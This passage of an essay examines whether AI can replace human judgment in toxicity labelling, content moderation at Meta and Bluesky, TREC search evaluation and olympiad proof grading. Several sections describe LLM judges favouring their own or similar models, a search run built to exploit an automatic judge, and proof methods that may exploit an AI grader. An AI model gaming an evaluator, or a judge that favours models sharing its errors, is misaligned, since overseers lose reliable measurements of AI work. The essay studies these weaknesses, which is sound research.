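It may be too strong to call a toxicity rating a mistake, since a reader who takes offence at a word really is offended. Toxicity depends partly on how people react, which varies from person to person. *Annotators with Attitudes*, a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, found that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

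This changes what "accuracy" means. Suppose 70% of outsiders would call a certain comment toxic, but only 10% of the community whose slang it uses. If outsiders make up 80% of the annotators, the share who call it toxic is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

and the majority label is "toxic". A classifier that returns that label gets credit for a correct answer, although nine in ten members of the community would reject it. If members of the community make up 80% of the panel instead, the share falls to 0.22 and the same classifier is wrong. Whoever recruits the annotators has settled the question before any machine sees the comment.

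Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a way to make that choice openly in *Jury Learning* (2022). Their model predicts how each individual annotator would label a comment. The platform specifies a jury, such as one with half its members from the group under discussion, and the model returns that jury's likely verdict. The method doesn't determine which jury is right, and when moderators and other practitioners chose their own, 14% of the verdicts changed.

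A platform can avoid some of this by asking annotators to apply a written policy regardless of how they feel about the post. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and had three trained native speakers compare each one with Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. The annotators sorted tweets into hateful, merely offensive and neutral, and still reached a kappa of only 0.50. Agreement ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. In one part of the sample, 423 tweets received at least one hateful label. Of these, 103 received three, 151 received two, and 169 received only one.

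Written rules therefore reduce the disagreement but don't remove it. They also move the value judgment into the policy, as Douek predicted. Having a human moderator doesn't guarantee a fair reading either. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that both people and machines silenced users who described their own experiences of racism.

### Language models as moderators

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, March 2023) compared ChatGPT with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. On 6,183 tweets and news articles, ChatGPT was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. Accuracy meant agreement with trained research assistants, so the test could not have shown ChatGPT doing better than they did. The tasks, which included deciding whether a text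 was relevant to a subject, what topic it covered and which side it took, were also easier to define than hate speech.

OpenAI tried GPT-4 on moderation itself and described the results that August in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation*. Policy experts wrote a rule and labelled a small set of examples. GPT-4 read the rule and labelled the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasoning, rewrote the ambiguous parts of the rule and tried again. GPT-4 labelled about as well as moderators with light training, but worse than experienced moderators. A little earlier, translation metrics had similarly done better than crowd workers but worse than professionals.

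When moderation rules change, a classifier needs thousands of new labels, while a language model used this way needs a new instruction, which can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, and 26,298 in Meta's.

#### Hate speech in ordinary traffic

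Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective, other classifiers and GPT-5.1 on their tweets. They measured precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags), and no system did well on both. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision, and the classifiers did especially poorly outside the European languages.

Part of the difficulty is that hate speech is rare. Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. Suppose a system catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 tweets, it would flag 261 of the 290 hateful ones and 997 that were not, so about four in five flags would be mistakes. On a benchmark in which half the posts are hateful, about 99% of the same system's flags would be correct. Good benchmark results from earlier years were therefore a poor guide to performance on a real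 platform.

The annotators' votes give a rough idea of how well a person would have done. In the group of 423 tweets, they gave 780 "hateful" labels, of which 611 went to tweets that a majority called hateful. An individual annotator's precision was therefore about 78%, and recall, calculated similarly, was about 80%. These figures overstate the annotators' performance because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. Even so, the annotators probably did much better than GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

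The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which ones were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. A moderator reviewing that group would find about one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that AI should select tweets for human moderators, who should make the decisions. By their estimate, preventing 80% of users' exposure to English-language hate speech this way would have cost Twitter about 1.3% of its annual revenue. Twitter's actual enforcement was far below that level, since 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

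#### Against a platform's own system

Majumdar and colleagues had better results with newer models. They collected 4,000 posts from Bluesky, and members of the research team labelled each one under Bluesky's policy, with a kappa of 0.81. A quarter of the posts were a random sample of everything on the site. These are the results for that quarter:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
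| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

F1 combines the other two columns:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The measure treats a wrongful removal and a missed violation as equally bad. Gemini 3.5 did nearly three times as well as Bluesky by that standard, but almost half of the posts it flagged didn't break the rules, while Bluesky made no wrongful removals. A platform that cared mainly about free expression might therefore prefer its existing system. The comparison also depends on very few posts, because only 2.7% of the 1,000 randomly sampled posts broke the rules.

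Bluesky uses software to label pornography and gore, and people to label threats, rudeness and intolerance. Bluesky's low recall is not evidence that its moderators judge badly, since they probably never saw most of the posts they "missed". The study shows that a model that reads everything finds more than a moderation system that can't, but it does not show how the models would compare with moderators reading the same posts.

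The models did use the policy. When the researchers gave them detailed rules as well as the category names, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and came closer to the human labels. They still disagreed with one another about rudeness. Gemma 4 often labeled posts rude that Qwen 3.5 labeled safe.

#### Reclaimed slurs again

Chance and Chang tested eight language models and Perspective on 300 posts that contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory use. The models' kappa with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, nearly every model scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right more often than all but two of the systems. Those two did better only after the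 researchers added definitions to their instructions.

Adding definitions did not always help the models interpret posts. When the policy given to ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, allowed reclaimed language, the model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but this was because it became more lenient towards every post, including the derogatory ones.

These results are weaker evidence about current AI than they appear. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were old by November 2026. Several of the moderation models can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", and the researchers counted every "unsafe" as "derogatory", though a cautious system might flag any slur regardless of who used it. The human annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the group, which a moderator often cannot know and which can determine whether a slur is derogatory.

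#### Scoring the 2018 forecasts

Zuckerberg's forecast has come true within its window if it meant only that AI would get into some of the nuances. By 2023 GPT-4 could apply a written policy about as well as a lightly trained moderator, which surely meets that standard. The stronger version, that AI would find and remove most hate speech without removing much else, had not come true on any test described here, but it has until April 2028.

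Selman estimated that a machine with ethical reasoning would take until at least 2038. Language models became useful moderators even though no one had settled whether they can reason ethically, just as Page's essay grader had matched teachers' grades without reading the essays for meaning.

Gillespie's claim that platforms will always need people to spot new forms of abuse still holds. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) similarly argues that AI "can only look backward" while language and communities change. The argument has weakened somewhat since 2018, because a moderator can now explain a new insult to a model in a sentence, but somebody still has to notice the insult and decide whether it breaks the rules.

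### Meta replaces its reviewers

By May 2025, Meta was claiming in its quarterly integrity report that language models were starting to exceed human performance "for select policy areas". WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, an NPR story mainly about the company's plan to automate its reviews of product risks, reports the claim.

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for enforcing its rules "over the next few years", each one only after it had consistently done better than current methods. It would also rely less on the outside contractors who employ many of its reviewers. The announcement included results from early tests:

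- The systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any review team had caught.
- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- The systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- Views of advertisements with scams or other serious violations fell by 7%.

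Most of these figures concern fraud, and none concerns hate speech. In fraud cases, software has information that a person reading a post does not. In one of Meta's examples, the AI recognised an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. People do badly at spotting scams from text alone. The annotators in the study by Tonneau and colleagues had an average kappa of only 0.25 on scams across the eight languages, compared with 0.71 on adult content. When a machine catches more fraud than reviewers do, the reason may therefore be better data rather than better judgment.

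Meta also said that experts would design, train and evaluate the systems, and that people would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as reports to the police and appeals from users whose accounts Meta had disabled. It did not promise this for appeals over a single deleted post.

#### From a few years to a few months

The timetable soon shortened. In May Meta cut 8,000 jobs, including some in teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. In June the Financial Times reported that AI was already doing about half of Meta's content review and that Meta wanted to raise that share to 90% by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026) repeats these figures in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, but the headline is misleading because the figures are shares of review tasks, not of staff. The News International's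 *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) makes clear that the target also applies only to some kinds of content.

The change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, though the company says its motive is quality. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. A model can do better than any one reviewer by averaging out individual carelessness, but it will keep the errors the reviewers shared. If Meta stops employing most reviewers, its models will also have fewer new human decisions to learn from when slang or politics changes.

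#### The complaints in November

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who said the change was going badly. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The employees said the AI missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rules. Users then found it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee told the Guardian human reviewers were "kind of essential" for nuanced decisions.

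Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, when enforcing the rules, and found 10% more of the real violations. It added that users can appeal.

Both sides could be right. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes at the same rate in every language. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in the languages that account for 90% of decisions, and 50% more in all the others, its overall rate relative to people is

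0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87

which is 13% fewer mistakes. Meta could report that average truthfully while moderation got much worse for a tenth of its decisions. The company said in March that the new systems would work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but it gave no error rate for any of them.

Meta also hasn't said who decided what counted as a mistake. The comparison would be a good one if Meta's own specialists decided without knowing whether a person or a machine had made each decision. If the standard was an earlier reviewer's verdict, the AI had an advantage because it had learned from similar verdicts. It is also unclear which people the AI beat. A contractor with seconds to review each post is easier to beat than a specialist with time to look at the context, as OpenAI's trial had shown.

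An AI with a lower error rate than the reviewers can still make more errors in total if it makes more decisions. If its error rate is 13% lower and it makes 20% more decisions, it makes about 4% more errors (0.87 × 1.2 ≈ 1.04).

The evidence on the other side also has gaps. The employees were anonymous and had seen colleagues lose their jobs, and they gave the Guardian examples and impressions, not rates. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But the count depends on which cases reach the group, and it doesn't show whether AI, people or changes in Meta's priorities were responsible for the takedowns. Published error rates for each language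 and type of rule, measured by outside reviewers on a random sample, would settle most of the dispute.

TikTok has also moved towards AI moderation. Tonneau and colleagues cite an October 2024 Reuters report that its owner, ByteDance, was cutting hundreds of jobs as it made the change.

### Appeals against automated removal

One argument for these cuts, whatever their effect on accuracy, is that they spare people from doing this work. Moderators spend their days looking at violence and abuse, often for low pay, and some suffer lasting psychological harm. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who complains that people disapprove when companies expose workers to this material, then object to the loss of jobs and accountability when AI takes over.

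One compromise is for machines to review most of the material and for people to handle appeals. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires something similar. Platforms may not decide complaints about removals solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this may let staff oversee the complaints system as a whole without examining every complaint. On that reading, a user who appeals an automated decision could receive another automated decision.

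The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has changed its position as automation has spread. When platforms sent moderators home early in the pandemic in 2020, EFF called on the platforms to promise to restore and expand human review after the crisis. By 7 July 2026, it had accepted that automation was permanent, writing that the question was no longer whether companies would use AI to moderate but under what conditions.

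Three days later EFF published eight recommendations, including that companies disclose when they use automation and regularly check it for bias, especially in languages with little training data. EFF still wants automation to help moderators, not replace them, partly because of automation's record. According to leaked Meta documents that EFF cites, software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This objection is about accuracy, so better models could overcome it. EFF's demand that people decide every appeal is an authority claim, and it goes further than Meta's promise about disabled accounts or the looser reading of the European law.

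## Search results, and the problem of machines grading machines

People disagree about whether a document answers a query, much as they disagree about whether a post is hateful. Search researchers have relied on people's judgments of relevance since the 1960s and have long studied the effect of having different people make them. Since 2023 they have argued over whether a language model can make these judgments.

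### How TREC tests search engines

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1991. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, describes how it works:

1. Participants receive a fixed collection of documents and a list of queries. Each search engine returns a ranked list of documents for every query, and its full set of lists is called a run.
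2. NIST merges the top documents from all the runs into a pool.
3. An assessor, often the person who wrote the query, reads the pool and decides which documents are relevant. This usually takes six contractors two to four weeks. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.
4. The organisers score each run against the assessors' verdicts and rank the runs.

In many recent contests, assessors grade each passage from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (devoted to the query and answers it). A common score, nDCG, gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the list. If the result in position i has grade gᵢ, then

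DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

and nDCG divides this by the DCG of the best possible order. Three results with grades 3, 0 and 2 have a DCG of 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order, 3, 2, 0, would give 4.26, so the nDCG is 0.94. The version called nDCG@20 counts only the first 20 results.

In 1998 Ellen Voorhees showed that assessors disagree about which documents are relevant, but that switching assessors hardly changes the ranking of the search engines. A model judge could therefore be useful to TREC even if it often disagreed with the assessors about individual documents, provided its judgments produced the same ranking of search engines as theirs.

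### Rankings from people and from UMBRELA

Microsoft has used language models alongside expert human labellers for most of Bing's offline measurements since late 2022, before the main objections appeared in print. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Guglielmo Faggioli and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to regrade an earlier TREC contest. The ranking of the runs based on its grades correlated with the human one, with a Kendall's tau of 0.86. They still argued against dropping human assessors, mainly because "LLMs are not people".

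Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, released an open version of Bing's method. Their program gives GPT-4o a query, a passage and the definitions of the grades, and asks for a grade. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, then tried it during TREC 2024, in a contest on retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model writes an answer from passages that a search engine has found. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs. For 27 of the 301 queries, NIST's assessors graded the passages without any help from the model. These are the values of tau between the two rankings:

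| Measure | Runs ranked on all 27 queries | Average for a single query |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Share of relevant passages found in the first 100 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

A tau of 0.89 means that UMBRELA and the assessors put about 94% of pairs of runs in the same order. Agreement on single queries was much lower, but many of those errors cancelled out across queries. The study concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments" for ranking runs. Having people edit the model's grades, or grade only the results the model had kept, brought no clear benefit. Soboroff, who had argued against using models this way, was one of the authors.

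The assessors were stricter than UMBRELA. They agreed on the top grade for 263 passages, but UMBRELA also gave it to 384 that the assessors placed one grade lower. Some of the assessors' grades look wrong, though. For a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European heritage. No second assessor graded the same queries, so the study can't show whether another person would have matched the official ranking better than UMBRELA did.

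A month later, Clarke and Dietz rejected the conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). Both had worked with Faggioli on the 2023 paper. They pointed out that some runs were so bad that any judge could identify them, which raised tau, just as terrible translation systems had made BLEU look reliable. Among the 20 best runs, tau was only 0.51, meaning that UMBRELA reversed the assessors' order for about one pair in four. It ranked the assessors' top run sixth.

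This matters because researchers reuse TREC's judgments to show that a new search engine beats the best existing ones. But the leading runs had similar scores and there were only 27 queries, so a second team of assessors might also have reordered the runs. Clarke and Dietz accept that noise may explain some of the differences.

### The circularity argument

Soboroff's objection would apply even if a model judge were very accurate. Search engines and model judges both predict which documents are relevant. If the judge's predictions become the answer key, a search engine that ranks documents by those same predictions gets a perfect score, and one that finds a relevant document the judge missed loses points for it.

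Suppose a judge labels documents as relevant or irrelevant and is right 90% of the time. It scores three systems:

| System | True accuracy | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the judge | 90% | 100% |
| A perfect system | 100% | 90% |
| A system whose errors are independent of the judge's | 80% | 74% |

The last score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, because the judge also gives the system credit when both are wrong. The judge correctly ranks the perfect system above the 80% one, so an imperfect judge can identify some systems that are better than itself, but it overrates systems that share its mistakes.

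Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that shared mistakes can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One model gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and another gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The first model agrees with the judge on 95 questions and the second on 85, so the better model gets the lower score.

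Soboroff accepts that a human answer key has the same ceiling, and he calls "super-human" results on such benchmarks measurement error. He thinks human performance is the right ideal for search because search engines exist to extend people's ability to understand information. His argument is therefore mainly about validity, so a more accurate model would not resolve it. He would allow a model to write the answer key if the model has information that the competing systems lack, such as human relevance judgments for some of the documents for the same query.

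Clarke's team had tested this danger by entering a run designed to exploit the automatic scoring. They pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs. The run ranked fifth by UMBRELA's judgments and 28th by the human assessors'. The team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so a system can gain an advantage by resembling the judge without copying it.

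Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results before submitting them:

| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five, tau fell to −0.40, but that is based on only ten pairs of runs, seven of which were in the wrong order. The drop in the top 20 was small because UMBRELA and the assessors already disagreed there. The scores themselves changed more. UMBRELA's grades gave twelve runs an nDCG above 0.95, while the assessors' grades gave them only 0.68 to 0.72.

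Reordering also consistently improved the runs' scores under the assessors' own grades. Developers therefore have a good reason to build the judge into their search engines, and the test can become circular without anyone trying to cheat.

Other experiments found the same favouritism. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used programs that reorder search results as judges. Each rated its own results highest, followed by those of programs from the same family. Clarke and Dietz also cite *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), in which Krisztian Balog and colleagues found a "clear and substantial bias" towards search engines that use language models for ranking.

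### Judges that overrate passages

UMBRELA's leniency is common among model judges. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on passages from two TREC contests. On the 0–3 scale, the models gave 45% to 67% of passages a higher grade than the assessors had, and 5% to 12% a lower one.

Overrating depended partly on the wording of the passage, so it could change the ranking of systems, whereas adding the same amount to every score would not. Yu and colleagues put the query itself, for example "do goldfish grow", at the start of irrelevant passages. One model, Gemma, then gave most of them the top grade, although Mistral and Qwen mostly did not. A judge like Gemma would favour search engines that match keywords, and website owners could exploit it by repeating likely queries.

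One proposal for saving human labour is to send people only the passages a model is unsure about, and *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes earlier work with this aim. The models that Yu and colleagues tested would be poor at choosing those passages, because they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how often the strongest models overrate passages or how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

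### Models that make the same mistakes

Testers often try to avoid self-preference by choosing a judge from a different company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that this is not enough, because judges also favour unrelated models that make mistakes similar to their own.

Their measure of similarity applies a formula like Cohen's kappa to the share of questions on which two models match, meaning both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for the models' confidence and whether they chose the same wrong answer.

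Nine judges then graded 39 models' written answers to hard questions without seeing an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen had scored 41% and Llama 51%.

Across all the models, a judge's scores correlated with a model's similarity to the judge at 0.84 on average. Much of that correlation is legitimate, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They could not show that similarity caused the higher scores, because they had no way to make a model less similar to the judge without also changing its ability.

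They also compared the errors of 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. If that trend continues, juries of models will offer less protection against shared errors as the models improve.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Another answer is to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. A tester has the judge grade a large sample and has people grade a small part of it:

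corrected score = judge's average on the large sample + (human average − judge's average, both on the small sample)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of a model's answers overall, but on the small sample that people also graded, it passes 89% and they pass 94%. Adding that 5-point gap to the overall score gives a corrected score of 95%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the judge's bias without requiring anyone to find its cause.

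The arithmetic in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows why the correction has to be measured again for each model. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones overrates a model that is right 50% of the time, scoring it 55%, and underrates a model that is right 90% of the time, scoring it 83%.

Correcting for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, is riskier. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting for length made an LLM judge worse at picking the best summaries in SummEval, because the human raters had also scored longer summaries higher.

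#### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that this kind of correction can reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. They also proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the human verdicts no more often than the model being graded answers correctly. In that case, the correction can save at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

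For example, suppose a new model gives 200 answers and 10 are wrong, so it is right 95% of the time. Three judges each agree with people on 95% of the answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | ρ² | Human labels needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0.47 | 526 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0.22 | 776 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Judge A finds every error, but half of its rejections are false alarms, so people still have to check how many are real. Judge C passes everything and saves no labels, despite its 95% agreement.

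The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong (or safe or unsafe), that the tester picks the answers for human grading at random, and that the method must give an unbiased score for any model. The researchers also proved the limit for judges that give probabilities, though only for this method of correction. The limit does not hold where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where the judge is much better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to three-quarters.

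Better judges therefore help most with grading weaker models. The limit applies when a new model is better than any available judge, which is also when people find it hardest to check its answers themselves.

In the main experiments, the number of labels could be cut by half or more only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The possible reduction was often far smaller. Earlier studies had rarely cut the number of labels by more than a third.

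#### Human labels in the judge's instructions

Human labels can also help an LLM judge before it starts grading. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 sixteen human-graded examples for each query. The model's agreement with NIST's assessors rose by 0.04 to 0.08 (Krippendorff's alpha) on five collections of short passages, but not on two collections of longer documents.

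Results improved on most of the passage collections when Claude Opus 5.5 wrote short grading programs for each query, using the same 16 examples. On four of those collections, the programs' rankings of the runs had a tau of 0.93 to 0.94 with the official rankings. TREC's 2024 pools averaged 332 passages per query, so grading only 16 would save a lot of work.

This does not contradict the factor-of-two limit, because the programs' scores may be biased. The examples also covered every grade, which the researchers could arrange only because NIST had already graded the passages. Three examples taken from the top of a keyword search barely helped. Every automatic method they compared was less reliable at ordering the ten best runs, the problem that Clarke and Dietz had raised two years earlier.

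TREC has kept its human assessors while it tests possible replacements. TREC Auto-Judge (2025) invites teams to submit automatic judges and scores them against the official results of other TREC contests. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that people still graded the passages in that contest. But they graded each passage by how many parts of the query it answered, using a list of parts that GPT-4.1 had drafted for people to review and edit.

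## Work that only experts were thought able to grade

By 2023 machines had outperformed crowd workers at rating translations and labelling tweets. In several fields, the claim that evaluation needs people then became a claim that it needs experts. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues made this claim about mathematics in *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025), writing that nobody could trust results from language models "without rigorous human validation". Others have made similar claims about medical advice, professional work and the review of scientific papers.

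### Marking olympiad proofs

A proof can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, so a grader has to follow every step. Petrov and colleagues tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried each problem four times. Four experts, who had all reached at least the final selection stage for a national olympiad team, marked the proofs from 0 to 7, with two assigned to each problem. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 averaged 2.0 or less.

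The researchers then gave the same proofs to three model judges, along with the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked proof. These are some of the totals out of 42:

| Author of the proofs | Human experts | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
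| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 4.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

Two of the judges gave about four times as many points as the experts, and o3-mini put QwQ first. They were given a correct solution but still gave credit for unjustified steps. The third judge, o4-mini, came much closer to the experts but favoured proofs by models from OpenAI, its own developer, by 41%. The human marking was also flawed, because the proofs of five models, including the four best, were not fully anonymous, but this could hardly explain gaps of 15 points or more.

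Eight months later, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reported far better results. It introduced IMO-Bench, a set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a reference solution and marking guidelines, graded 840 proofs by 14 models. The models' average marks from Gemini correlated with those from experts at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation was 0.87.

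Those correlations describe whole models, not individual proofs. Experts gave the models between 3% and 66% of the points on the harder problems. As with translation metrics, a grader can put models that differ this much in roughly the right order while misjudging many proofs.

In a second IMO-Bench test, five models sorted 1,000 individual proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the same category as the experts 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Even with a reference solution and guidelines, the Gemini grader sometimes missed major logical errors and marked down correct proofs that took an unusual approach. Luong and colleagues called human experts the gold standard for grading proofs and based their main results on expert grades. They used a model to check short final answers, where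 a model judge had agreed with people in 791 of 800 cases.

A grader may also become less reliable when developers use it as a target. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) used the IMO-Bench grader to evaluate a new method of writing proofs, and paid medallists and mathematicians to mark some of the same work. It recommends treating a gap between the grader's marks and the human marks as a possible sign that the method is exploiting the grader, as padding exploited e-rater.

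In October 2026 models still marked single proofs less consistently than experts did. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 American problems, each error worth a set number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts marked the 48 altered solutions with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the scheme and a reference solution. Some models consistently gave too many points, and Kimi K2.5 gave about two too many out of seven.

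The researchers narrowed the gap by changing the procedure. For every grade from 0 to 7, a model writes a defence of that grade. The same model then scores the defences for fairness, over and over, choosing at round t the grade g with the highest value of

(average score of g so far) + c√(2 ln t / N(g))

where N(g) counts how often it has already examined that grade and c sets how much it explores. The second term brings back grades that the model has neglected, so the effort goes to the plausible grades without settling too early on one. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from about 0.45 to 0.63 but did nothing for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which stayed at 0.66. With only 48 solutions to six problems these figures are rough, and stronger models than these were available by October.

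Experts are not very consistent when they grade harder mathematics. *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, had several people mark the answers to 18 questions. They agreed 94% of the time on whether the final result was right, but only 67% on whether the logic was faulty.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid this kind of marking by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean. They write every definition and step as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. If one step fails, the code does not compile. Because the kernel does not predict experts' judgments, nobody needs to measure its agreement with them.

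In 2025 Petrov and colleagues saw two drawbacks in this route. It made little use of the models' skill with ordinary language, and it would reject a mostly correct proof over a small error. The first drawback did not last. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In late November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. The proof was too long for any human referee to read. According to 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article from a Chinese popular-science outlet, it ran to about 17 million lines of code, and a computer checked them all.

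The 2025 warning about human validation therefore failed within 20 months on one point, whether the steps of a proof are valid. It failed because a change in the form of the work removed the need for judgment, not because model judges learned to mark proofs as well as experts.

Running the check can still take some effort. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof's 13 million lines were too much for the blogger's own machine, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores. Lean's kernel has also had a bug of a kind that could let a false proof through. These are engineering problems, and a larger computer or a second checking program can deal with them.

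### Whether it is the right theorem

A proof checker confirms that the code proves the statement written in the code. It cannot tell whether that statement is the one the mathematician meant. Xena illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

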